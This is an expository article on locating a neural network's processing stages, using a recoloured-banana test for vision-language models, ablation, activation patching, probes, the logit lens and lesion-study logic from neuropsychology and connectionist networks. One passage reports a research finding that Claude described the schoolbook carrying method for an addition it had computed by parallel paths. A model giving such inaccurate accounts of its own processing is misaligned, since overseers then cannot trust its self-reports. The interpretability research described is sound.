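# Inferring a neural network's internal processing stages from behavioural dissociations and self-reports

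## What a processing stage is and what it means to locate one

When a neural network gives a wrong answer, the fault can lie in how it took in the input, in what it computed from it, or in how it turned the result into an output. The answer usually looks the same in each case, so researchers have built methods for telling these faults apart in language models and in vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Some methods change the input or ask the model what it perceived, while others remove or overwrite numbers inside the network.

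Suppose someone recolours a photograph of a banana so that it is blue, gives it to a vision-language model and asks what colour this banana is. The model answers "yellow". (The wording matters. Had the question been what colour bananas usually are, "yellow" would be right.) Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, built a study of ten models around this case. "Yellow" turns out to be the minority outcome: depending on the model, the colour in the picture beat the usual colour on 58 to 96% of their recoloured images. But it does happen, and there are at least three explanations for it:

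- Encoding failure. The blue never entered the network's internal state in a usable form, so the later computation had little to go on except the word "banana" and general knowledge about bananas.
- Override. The internal state did contain the blue, and stored knowledge that bananas are yellow won out over it.
- Production failure. The network settled on blue, and the result got lost on the way to a word.

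Nooralahzadeh and colleagues consider only encoding failure and override, and their evidence favours override. Production failure seems unlikely for a word as common as "blue", though the answer "yellow" doesn't rule it out. The difference between encoding failure and override matters for repairing the model, because a better image encoder might fix an encoding failure but would do little about an override.

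### From an input to a word

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, and the methods depend on a few facts about how transformers run, which *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 splits "Colosseum" into four. It then turns each token into a long vector of numbers, called the input embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

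Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token position read from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it reads. Both add something to it, as Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write in one line:

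$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the layer adds. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer and position is an activation. (Researchers also use "activation" for the outputs of smaller components, such as a single attention head, one of several units that do the attention work of a layer side by side.)

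After the last layer $L$, the output layer rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

where LN is the rescaling step. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs again, so that a reply of ten tokens takes ten runs.

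To handle images, designs such as the LLaVA family add an image encoder (commonly CLIP or SigLIP) that turns the picture into a series of vectors. A connector converts these into the format of the language model's residual stream, where they take up their own positions as image tokens. The same layers then process both picture and text. In the banana example, the blue therefore affects the answer only if attention carries it, directly or through other positions, from the image tokens to the position where the model produces its answer.

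Within a run, information moves up through the layers and forward along the sequence. A late layer's result can reach an early layer only if the model outputs it as a token and then receives that token as input. Later positions can still use the activations at earlier positions. So when someone asks the model afterwards what colour it saw, the reply can in principle draw on internal states from the first answer as well as its wording, but whether it does is an empirical question.

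### Stages and locations

A processing stage is a step that takes in one kind of information and passes on another. It is defined by its function, such as working out the colour of the object in a picture. A location is the set of layers, units, directions or token positions that carry out a stage, such as layer 12 at the image tokens. The language model's own layers go on processing the image tokens after the image encoder has finished, so an encoding failure could happen in those layers. The architecture therefore doesn't support the easy assumption that perception happens in the image encoder, thought in the middle layers and speech in the last layers.

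*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the relation between stage and location. It starts from what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level, an account of the steps between input and output that is less detailed than the network's raw numbers but more detailed than its observable behaviour. For the banana, such an account might have three variables: the colour in the picture, the usual colour of that kind of object, and the answer. It would also have a rule for how the answer depends on the other two. The researcher then assigns each variable a set of activations in the network and a function that translates those activations into a value such as "blue".

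Researchers can test the assignment by taking the run on the blue banana and overwriting the activations assigned to "colour in the picture" with their values from a run on a green banana. The network should now give the answer that the simple account predicts when that variable changes to green. If this works across many pairs of images, there is a good case that those activations are where the network holds the colour. If it works on only some pairs, the account is an approximation, and the share of successes measures how good it is.

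Geiger and colleagues add that the concepts of interest are typically spread over overlapping sets of neurons. A location may then be a direction in activation space rather than a list of neurons, and one neuron may belong to several locations.

### Why layer order does not give a sequence of stages

Layers run in a fixed order, which makes it tempting to read depth as time and to expect stages to follow each other up the stack. Writing out the update rule over all layers shows the problem:

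$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}\right)$$

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, and the output layer reads the sum. Layer 3's contribution can therefore reach the output layer as directly as layer 30's, without passing through the layers in between. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view. It describes the residual stream as a communication channel in which any layer can read what any earlier layer wrote, and information stays until a later layer removes it. The paper rewrites a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP as a sum of separate paths from input to output, the shortest of which skips the attention layer.

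Depth imposes one constraint: layer 20 cannot influence layer 10 at the same position or any later one in the same run. This rules out some sequences of stages but isn't enough to establish one.

Parallel paths also occur in large models. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps. It reports that one path estimates the sum's rough size while another computes the last digit exactly, with neither coming first, and that the two combine to give 95.

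Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, used a blunter test of whether order matters, deleting single layers and swapping neighbouring ones. The models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, except when the first layer was changed, which was catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that a middle layer does not need the finished output of the layer directly below it. The models were small by present standards (up to 6.9 billion parameters across the whole study), so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

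The same paper still treats a layer's depth as a clue to its function. It proposes four rough stages: the model assembles word pieces into whole words and names, builds up features of the context, turns those features into candidate next tokens, and finally sharpens the prediction. It also warns that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that the pattern is an aggregate from which particular kinds of token will depart. Depth therefore seems a decent guide to where to look first, but poor evidence of what happened on a particular input.

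### The tools

Lincroft and colleagues divide the techniques for studying a network's internals into those that read its state and those that change it. Reading the state shows what information is present, but only changing it can show that the network uses that information. The list below adds dissociations and self-reports, two kinds of evidence that don't require access to the internals.

- A single dissociation is a result in which a manipulation impairs one task and spares another, or impairs it much less. In a double dissociation, a second manipulation does the reverse. The idea comes from the study of patients with brain damage, and the question is whether two tasks rely on at least partly different processes.
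- Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. Does the behaviour need this component?
- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another and measures the change in output. In the example that Lincroft and colleagues use, a model completes a sentence about the city of the Colosseum with "Rome"; after a patch from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, it says "Paris". Is the information at this location enough to shift the answer?
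- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the colour of an object, from a network's activations. Can anyone recover the property from this location? A yes leaves open whether the network itself makes any use of it.
- The logit lens applies the output layer to an intermediate layer. Which token would the network favour if it stopped here?
- Concept injection adds a vector that stands for a concept to a model's activations, often to test whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes one such vector, for text in capitals: the activations on a prompt in capitals minus those on a control prompt. Does the model's account of its own state change when the state does?
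- A self-report is a model's output about its own perception, state, reasons or actions. Taken alone it answers only the question of what the model says about itself. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is not what the trace had shown.

A blank reading from the logit lens is easy to mistake for an absence of information. Lombardo and colleagues compared the logit lens with a trained lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the output layer. At the first layer of two 32-billion-parameter models, the trained lens ranked the eventual token first, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, about 20% of the time. The plain logit lens showed almost nothing until the last part of the network. So if the logit lens finds no trace of "blue" at layer 5, "blue" may still be represented there in a form that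 the output layer can't decode.

### Three strengths of claim

Papers in this area make claims of quite different strength, sometimes in the same vocabulary.

The weakest claim is that two processes differ. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports an example from Anthropic's research in which Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. For the blue banana, a comparable result would be that a model can pick the blue banana out of two pictures but can't name its colour. Unless naming is simply the harder task, this would show that something needed for naming but not for picking is at fault, though not what it is or where it is.

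The stronger claim that one process fails on this input requires evidence about the specific run that produced "yellow". To call that run an override, a researcher has to show that the blue was present in a form the rest of the network normally uses, and that something else outweighed it. A probe that reads "blue" from the activations is only partial evidence. If later layers can't use what the probe found, the case is closer to an encoding failure. Production failure needs a separate check, such as a logit-lens reading of the last few layers. If "yellow" already leads there by a wide margin, an error in the final step from scores to word is unlikely.

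The claim that a process happens at a particular location demands the most from interventions. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) explains that patching can show that a location is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablation can show that it is necessary. The paper identifies 2.5 to 4.8% of attention heads as the ones that let a model answer from stored knowledge when the picture disagrees. Removing those heads flipped 68 to 96% of such answers to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8 to 7.5% of the answers that already followed the picture. This difference supports locating the process in those heads, because general damage to the network would have hurt both kinds of answer. Even so, the heads do different jobs, with some writing the answer into the residual stream and others steering the flow of information.

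The layer where a decision becomes visible is also not always a good place to change it. In one model that Nooralahzadeh and colleagues studied, adding a vector to favour the picture's colour over the object's usual colour raised accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points at the layer where the picture's colour overtook the usual one, and by at least 3.4 points at a layer near the input.

Locating a stage doesn't establish what happened on a particular input, either. The ablation figures are proportions of a test set, so any given "yellow" may be one of the cases that didn't flip. Conversely, evidence that the blue was present and lost can be good evidence for an override even when nobody knows which heads were responsible.

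## What a dissociation does and does not show

The psychologists who first relied on dissociations could not observe a brain-damaged patient's memory directly, so they inferred its parts from what the patient could still do. Someone who studies a neural network through its answers is in much the same position. Psychologists argued for decades about how far such inferences can go, and later tested them on small artificial networks that they had built and could damage deliberately.

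### The argument from patients

Suppose that damage to the temporal lobes leaves a patient bad at telling things apart by sight but still good at telling them apart by touch. Both abilities might depend on the temporal lobes, with the visual one more vulnerable to damage there. The dissociation therefore doesn't show that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber explained this in 1955, as Martin Davies recounts in *Double Dissociation* (2010).

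Often the task that damage impairs is just the harder one. Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of their cortex, from any part of it, but had no trouble with a simpler maze even after losing 50%. It would be odd to conclude that rats have one system for hard mazes and another for easy ones. Tim Shallice made the same point in his 1988 work on the logic of dissociations, using the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones.

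Teuber's solution was to look for a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who fails at touch but not at sight. If sight were merely the more vulnerable ability, damage should not impair touch and leave sight intact. Teuber thought conclusive proof required this double dissociation. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped his condition about the location of the damage, because they cared more about components of the mind than regions of the brain, and used double dissociations to argue for separate modules. A module in this sense is a component that makes a somewhat independent contribution and can in principle break down on its own.

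Dissociations had an early success in memory research. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that new information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. Patient HM fitted this model because, after surgery on his temporal lobes, he could repeat six digits but couldn't commit new events to long-term memory. The model did not fit patient KF, who could recall only the first of two digits but learned pairs of words normally. The natural explanation is that information can also reach long-term memory by a route that bypasses the short-term store.

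Davies lists three assumptions behind inferences of this kind:

- Modularity. The healthy system consists of fairly independent components, so damage can be selective.
- Subtractivity. Damage can weaken or remove components but cannot add new ones, and the remaining components go on working as before. A patient may still find a workaround that uses intact parts.
- Universality. All healthy people have the same components, connected in the same way, so two patients can count as two damaged copies of one system.

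Artificial networks meet the universality assumption better than patients do, because a researcher can damage the same network twice. They also meet the subtractivity assumption fairly well, since the weights can't reorganise unless someone trains the network again. Modularity is harder to assume, because it's partly what the researcher wants to find out.

Even if all three assumptions hold, differences in task difficulty can produce a double dissociation when the term is defined loosely. Suppose two tasks draw on one shared resource. Performance on Task 1 withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on Task 2 declines steadily. A patient with mild damage might score 90% on Task 1 and 70% on Task 2, and a patient with severe damage 20% and 40%. Each patient is better at a different task, but a single system at two levels of damage explains all four scores. Shallice called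 this pattern a resource artefact. To guard against it, he compared the patients with each other on each task. The first must score higher than the second on Task 1, and the second must score higher than the first on Task 2. This pair fails the test because the patient with severe damage scores lower on both tasks.

A common criterion for a dissociation was that one score falls within the normal range and the other below it. Two nearly equal scores can meet this criterion if they fall on either side of the boundary. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single-case studies* (2005) reports very high error rates for the conventional criteria when the patient's deficits on the two tasks are equal.

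### One underlying variable or several

In *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, Dunn and Kirsner (1988) raised the more basic objection that a single process can produce a double dissociation as well as a single dissociation. They proposed a stricter pattern called reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij define it in *Beyond Existence* (2003) as a pattern in which scores on both tasks move in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair.

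State-trace analysis, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, is a way to see this on a graph. The researcher plots the score on one task against the score on the other, with one point for each condition. If only one quantity inside the system varies between conditions, the points should lie on a single curve.

Take the blue banana again, with invented numbers. Task A is to name the colour in the picture, and Task B is to give the usual colour of the object. A researcher tests an intact network and then two damaged versions of it:

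| Condition | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Lesion 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Lesion 2 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

To see whether one underlying variable $p$ could produce these scores, we write them as $A = g_A(p)$ and $B = g_B(p)$ and assume that each function is monotonic, meaning that it never changes direction as $p$ increases. We call the values of $p$ in the three conditions $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$.

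If both functions rise with $p$, the two lesions' scores on Task A (0.50 and 0.85) require $p_1 < p_2$, but their scores on Task B (0.85 and 0.50) require $p_1 > p_2$, which is a contradiction. If both functions fall, the inequalities reverse and still contradict each other. So one function must rise and the other must fall.

The intact network scores higher than the network with Lesion 1 on both tasks. If $g_A$ rises and $g_B$ falls, Task A requires $p_0 > p_1$ and Task B requires $p_0 < p_1$, which is another contradiction. If $g_A$ falls and $g_B$ rises, both inequalities reverse and still contradict each other. So no pair of monotonic functions fits the scores.

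The two lesions without the intact network would not have been enough. Let $p$ be the strength with which stored knowledge pulls on the answer, and let

$$A = 0.85 - 0.35p, \qquad B = 0.50 + 0.35p.$$

At $p = 1$ this gives (0.50, 0.85), and at $p = 0$ it gives (0.85, 0.50), so changing $p$ alone produces the whole cross-over. Kadlec and van Rooij note that a cross-over between two conditions does suffice if the experimenter assumes that the variable affects both tasks in the same direction. Shallice's safeguard also depends on this assumption. It is reasonable when the variable is the amount of healthy tissue, but it can be false in a neural network. The attention heads that Lietzow and colleagues removed helped a model answer from stored knowledge and stopped it from answering from the picture, so removing them affected the two kinds of answer in opposite directions.

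The intact network's results close this gap, but only just. A single dial could still nearly fit all three points if the pull of stored knowledge has a middle range in which the network does well at both tasks, while too strong a pull ruins Task A and too weak a pull ruins Task B. If the functions are monotonic, the only mismatch is that each lesion also lowers the score by 0.05 on the task it mostly spares. Either of these small losses, if real, is enough to reject the single dial. But with 200 questions per task, each is only about one and a half standard errors, so the evidence against a single dial is much weaker than the evidence for the large losses.

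Dropping monotonicity weakens the argument further. Kadlec and van Rooij construct a case in which two processes both help a task, but the second weakens as the first grows. If the first has strength $p_1$ and the second has strength $-p_1^2$, and the score is their sum, then

$$\text{score} = p_1 - p_1^2,$$

which rises until $p_1 = 0.5$ and then falls. The two processes are locked together, so only one thing is free to vary, and the system can still produce a reversed association. Dunn and Kirsner had claimed that the pattern requires processes that are functionally independent of each other.

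Bamber later argued that state-trace analysis never needed monotonicity. In *State trace analysis*, Ashby and Bamber (2022) prove that, under weak assumptions, a model with one varying parameter produces a one-dimensional shape, a model with two produces a two-dimensional one, and so on. The one-dimensional curve may bend back on itself. The method is therefore more general, but three experimental conditions can no longer rule out a single parameter, because some curve passes through any three points. To rule one out without assuming monotonicity, a researcher needs enough conditions to see whether the points fill a region of the graph. This is much easier with a network, where one can apply two lesions at many strengths and in many combinations, than with patients.

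Even then, the result is a count of parameters, and Ashby and Bamber stress that this does not reveal the number of systems. In their example, a standard model of how people sort things into categories has one parameter for how well the person can tell items apart and another for how attention is divided. Varying both fills a region of the graph, although there is only one model. Another paper entitled *State-trace analysis*, on dissociable processes in a connectionist network, found the same problem in simulations. Changing the learning rate of a simple recurrent network was enough to produce several curves where a single process should supposedly give one.

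### Plaut's reading network

Connectionist networks, which are artificial networks of simple units that learn from examples, allowed a direct test of the inference from a double dissociation to separate modules. If damaging a network without separate modules could produce a double dissociation, the inference would fail at least sometimes. David Plaut claimed to have produced one this way in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995).

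His network came from Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, a study of a reading disorder in which patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean". Most such patients read concrete words better than abstract ones. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, quotes figures for two patients who together form a double dissociation. PW read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract words, while CAV read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract words. Each patient did better than the other on one type of word, so if the differences are statistically sound, the pair passes Shallice's test. The traditional conclusion would be that the brain has separate modules for concrete and abstract words.

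The network maps a word's spelling to its meaning, and then its meaning to its sound. As Bullinaria describes it, 32 units represent letters at particular positions and feed 10 hidden units, which feed 98 units for features of meaning. Another 10 hidden units connect the meaning units to 61 units for speech sounds. The meaning and sound layers each have 10 "clean-up" units, which receive the layer's current pattern and send signals back to it. Over several cycles, these units bring a rough pattern closer to the meaning or sound of a word the network has learned. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words and gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones.

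When Plaut removed connections from the letters to the first hidden layer, the network mostly had trouble with abstract words, and when he removed connections to the clean-up units for meaning, it mostly had trouble with concrete words. This happened because concrete words have more features. The clean-up units can use those features to restore a concrete word's pattern from a poor start, so damage to the earlier connections matters less for these words and damage to the clean-up matters more. Abstract words have few features, make less use of the clean-up, and depend more on a good signal from the letters.

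Some parts of the network matter more for one kind of word than for the other, but no part was built specifically for concrete or abstract words, and both sites help read both kinds. In Plaut's summary, the specialisation is not transparently related to the network's structure. Someone trying to identify a failed stage could correctly infer from the double dissociation that the two sites do different jobs, but would be wrong to describe those jobs as reading concrete words and reading abstract words. One site uses the letters to produce a first guess at the meaning, and the other refines that guess. The experimenter's categories of concrete and abstract words only happen to depend on these jobs to different degrees.

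A second finding is a bigger problem for the traditional method. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) report in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that random damage to either of Plaut's sites could produce either deficit. Damage to the letter connections mainly caused problems with abstract words, but some lesions there affected concrete words more, and the clean-up site showed the reverse pattern. Two simulated patients could therefore form a double dissociation even if both had damage to the same set of connections.

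Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network, in which 51 letter units connect directly to 113 features of meaning and the features connect to each other. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80% of the connections at random. This gave 100 simulated patients for each kind of damage. After damage to the letter connections, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. After damage to the connections among the features, patients did worse on concrete words in all but a few borderline cases.

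The replication therefore supports the finding for only one of Plaut's two sites. It measures performance as the distance between the network's output and the correct pattern of features, and its standard is generous, because any simulated patient on the far side of the line of equal performance counts as having the opposite deficit. The paper's defence is that neuropsychologists have often accepted a single patient with a disproportionate impairment as evidence. That is a fair criticism of neuropsychologists, but it is less convincing as evidence that the reversals are large.

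### Whether the effect survives in larger networks

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) damaged small networks trained on two tasks and asked how the resulting dissociations might scale up. By 1995 they had concluded, apparently contradicting Plaut, that double dissociations in small networks become single ones as the networks grow and spread their processing over more units.

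Bullinaria's later chapter explains the reason. A unit $i$ adds up contributions from the units $j$ that feed it, each equal to a weight times an activity. The share of the total that comes from one connection is

$$C = \frac{w_{ij}\,a_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}\,a_k},$$

where $a_j$ is the activity of unit $j$. If every share is far below one, losing a connection barely matters, and damage has a smooth effect. But positive and negative contributions can cancel, so in a small network a single contribution may be larger than the total. Removing it then swings the output wildly. The unit behind it is acting as a tiny module of its own, and which items suffer is an accident of which connections went missing. In Bullinaria's simulations such large contributions were common with 30 hidden units and rare with 100. He warns that avoiding them can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as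 the task strictly requires.

The only pattern left in the larger networks is that damage impairs irregular items before regular ones. Regular items support each other in training. Practice on "dint", for example, helps the network pronounce "tint", while practice on "pint" makes its pronunciation of "tint" worse. The network therefore learns regular items sooner and more securely, and loses them later. Bullinaria and Chater found the same order whether they removed units, removed connections, shrank all the weights or added noise to them.

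This order matches the performance of KT, one of two well-known reading patients, who read every regular word and every made-up word correctly but only 47% of irregular words. A damaged network shows the same pattern. The other patient, WB, read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. Damage to a single-route network does not reproduce WB's pattern. WB's single dissociation is informative on its own because it runs against the order that the single-route model predicts.

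How often a network sees each item in training also affects which items damage hurts most. Virginia Marchman reported in 1993 that damage to her network for English past tenses hurt regular verbs more than irregular ones, the opposite of Bullinaria and Chater's result. But she had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Bullinaria reproduced the reversal by changing the frequencies, and argues that she had mistaken a frequency effect for a regularity effect. He then found an exception to his own earlier conclusion. With irregular items about 30 times as frequent as regular ones, light damage mostly hurt the regular items and heavy damage mostly hurt the irregular ones. By choosing suitable amounts of two kinds of damage (removing hidden units and removing connections), he produced a full cross-over double dissociation in a large, distributed network. This took careful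 balancing, but he points out that natural languages have a similar balance, since irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

On Bullinaria's own evidence, distributed networks can produce double dissociations, but they don't do so easily once the experimenter has controlled for frequency and similar factors.

Bullinaria doesn't regard Plaut's network as a counterexample either. He thinks the two damage sites contribute to different degrees to the two kinds of word, so he expects damage to them to have opposite effects, and he sees the only disagreement as whether to call the sites modules. He would prefer that everyone stopped using the word. His account seems right about the average effect of damage at each site, but it doesn't explain the reversals within a single site, because it relies on a difference between two sites.

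Small size may well explain those reversals, though. Plaut's hidden layers had ten units each. In Malharin and colleagues' network, a word has at most four letters, and each letter at each position has its own unit. A feature of meaning therefore appears to receive direct input from a given word through at most four connections. By Bullinaria's standard, that is far from distributed, and random removal should produce large chance effects in both directions. Repeating the experiment with many more units per letter would show whether the reversals persist.

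### Two faults in one system

McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, give an example that doesn't depend on random accidents. They trained a network with one hidden layer to produce English past tenses, both regular ones such as "liked" and exceptions. The intact network got everything right. They then trained it again with one of two handicaps in place from the start. The first was the removal of 80% of its connections. The second left the connections alone but hid the regular ending in 60% of cases, by setting the units for that ending to zero in the past tense the network was trained to produce. This second handicap simulates a child often failing to hear the faint "t" or "d" at the end of a verb.

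| Network | Regular verbs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending missed 60% of the time | 38% | 97% |

This is a reversed association. Both handicaps lower both scores relative to the intact network, but going from one handicap to the other raises one score and lowers the other. Dunn and Kirsner's logic therefore rules out a single variable with monotonic effects, correctly, because McClelland and Lupyan varied two things. It would be wrong to infer from these two variables that the network has one system for rules and another for exceptions, because the same connections handle both kinds of verb. Exceptions suffer from missing connections because getting them right depends on detecting particular combinations of sounds. Regular verbs suffer when the network rarely receives the ending it is supposed to learn.

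McClelland and Lupyan say in a footnote that they wouldn't defend this example as a model of real children, whose hearing problems would presumably affect some exceptions too. The handicaps were also present during learning, so neither network is a healthy one with something subtracted, and the traditional argument assumes subtractivity. Still, the example bears directly on the problem of telling faulty input from faulty computation. One handicap corrupts the information the network learns from, the other limits what the network can compute, and the pattern of scores separates the two. A researcher who knew to look for these two faults could tell them apart from the table, but a researcher looking for a rule module and an exception module would take the same scores as evidence of those.

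### What remains of the inference

Davies accepts that the step from double dissociation to separate modules is logically invalid, but argues that this matters little because evidence in empirical science never entails the theory that explains it. In his account, cognitive neuropsychologists were always inferring the best available explanation from the evidence, and a double dissociation only has to shift the balance of support between competing theories. The network simulations added more explanations to compare.

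The case of KF supports him. Under the dominant model of memory, nobody could lose short-term memory and still form long-term memories, so a single well-tested patient was enough to cast serious doubt on the model, without any general rule about double dissociations. Nick Chater is much more sceptical about the general inference, but he makes a compatible point in *How much can we learn from double dissociations?* (2003) that even a single dissociation is a powerful constraint if a whole class of models can't reproduce it.

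But if a double dissociation is only as good as the alternatives it rules out, as Davies's defence implies, someone has to list the alternatives and judge how likely they are. Chater shows how long the list can get. One person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, yet they don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Nearly everything is shared except for some small step late in the process. Chater also describes a double dissociation that arises from differences in back-up strategies. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write on a blackboard with it. A person with injured legs can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand, and the dissociation comes entirely from what each person can do instead. Subtractivity holds in this case, since nothing new has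 grown, but the inference to separate systems still fails.

Davies argues that knowing where patients' lesions are may make a double dissociation more useful for choosing between theories of the mind, even though cognitive neuropsychologists had dropped lesion location from Teuber's definition. Researchers who ablate components of language models know exactly where the damage is, which gives them an initial advantage over those who studied patients.

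Plaut's reply would require a bigger change in practice. If lesions of the same size at the same site can have opposite effects, a patient's deficit is one draw from a distribution, and choosing two striking patients means choosing two extremes. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and concluded that these were the tails of an ordinary bell curve. Plaut and Behrmann (2013), in *Response to Susilo and Duchaine*, apply the idea to reports of patients who can't recognise faces but can read, and of others with the reverse problem. They argue that such reports are hard to interpret when little is known about patients with comparable damage who are impaired at both, most of whom would never appear in the literature. They want researchers to consider the full distribution of effects of brain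 damage.

This standard seems better, and it keeps what was useful about double dissociations. In Plaut's network, the distributions for the two sites overlap but have different averages, which is evidence that the sites function differently. A pair of hand-picked cases could have come from either site. A single patient can still count against some theories under this standard, since KF would have been just as much of a problem for a model on which cases like his should not occur at all.

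Collecting the full distribution of lesion effects in patients takes many years and depends on who happens to have a stroke, but a short script can collect it for a network. A researcher who ablates hundreds of components and then reports the two with the cleanest opposite effects has selected from the tails, as the old case studies did, even though the whole distribution was easy to report. The obvious comparison is with many random lesions of the same size, scored on the same two tasks.

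## Finding the failing stage by changing only the input

Lesion studies compare two tasks in a damaged system. Another method from psychology studies a single task in an intact system, changing only what the person sees or has to do. It suits vision-language models because anyone who can send a model pictures and questions can use it, even if the weights are private.

### Additive factors

Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factor method in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). Suppose people respond to a digit in two stages, first identifying it and then carrying out a response, and the second stage starts when the first one ends. The reaction time is then the sum of the two durations:

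$$RT = T_{\text{identify}} + T_{\text{respond}}$$

Blurring the digit should increase only the first term, and asking for a more complicated response should increase only the second. If so, blurring adds the same number of milliseconds whichever response the experimenter asks for, and the two effects are additive. If the added time depends on the response, the effects interact, and some part of this account is wrong.

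Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, describes a test that Smulders and colleagues ran in 1995. People saw a digit, either intact or degraded, and pressed either one key or a sequence of three. Degrading the digit added about 35 ms to the reaction time and the longer response added about 25 ms, with an interaction of only 2 ms (give or take 5). Electrical recordings from the scalp also showed when the brain began to prepare one hand rather than the other. Degrading the digit added 34 ms before that moment and 1 ms after it, while the longer response added 4 ms before and 21 ms after. The recordings therefore support the boundary between stages that the reaction times suggested.

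Additive effects alone are weaker evidence. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, says that they support the combined hypothesis that the stages run one after the other and that each manipulation affects only one of them, but don't imply either part. Some rival models also produce additive effects, although he points out that those proposed so far still contain distinct processes that respond to different manipulations. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, is more pessimistic and argues that additive effects on a single overall measure are uninformative about whether there is more than one module.

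Reaction time doesn't help identify the failing stage in a transformer that answers in one word. Each token passes through every layer once, however hard the question, and blurring an image without resizing it doesn't change the number of image tokens, so the computation takes just as long. A model that writes out its reasoning takes longer on some questions, but the extra tokens could reflect difficulty at any stage.

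In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) counted layers instead, using the logit lens to read out the predictions of 18 language models at each layer. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a tempting wrong one, such as Chicago instead of Springfield for the capital of Illinois. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. Their "change of mind" is the strongest preference for the wrong answer at any layer, minus any preference for it that remains at the end. Decisions generally came later when the wrong answer was tempting. On capital cities, one 13-billion-parameter model gave a higher probability to the tempting city in its middle layers and to the correct one at the end.

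These measures require access to the network's internals, and even with them, Sternberg's argument that delays add up doesn't apply. It assumes that one stage finishes before the next begins. Layers can contribute to the residual stream in parallel, so there is no particular reason to expect the delays from two manipulations to add up, when measured in layers, even if they affect different stages.

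### Accuracy in place of time

Accuracy is available for any model, but stages combine differently in it. Suppose a correct answer requires the model to perceive the picture correctly, with probability $p$, and then to reason correctly, with probability $r$. If the two succeed or fail independently,

$$P(\text{correct}) = p \times r, \qquad \log P(\text{correct}) = \log p + \log r.$$

So the effects should add in logarithms and multiply in raw accuracy. Say that perception succeeds 90% of the time on clear pictures and 60% on blurred ones, and reasoning succeeds 80% of the time on easier problems and 50% on harder ones:

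| | Easier problem (0.8) | Harder problem (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear picture (0.9) | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Blurred picture (0.6) | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy lost to blurring | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Blurred accuracy ÷ clear accuracy | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Blurring and difficulty affect different stages by construction, but they interact in raw accuracy, because blurring lowers accuracy by 24 points on the easier problems and 15 on the harder ones. Applying the reaction-time rule directly to raw accuracy would therefore lead to the false conclusion that they affect a common stage. Comparing ratios gives the right answer, because blurring multiplies accuracy by two thirds in both columns, which is the same as subtracting 0.41 from its natural logarithm.

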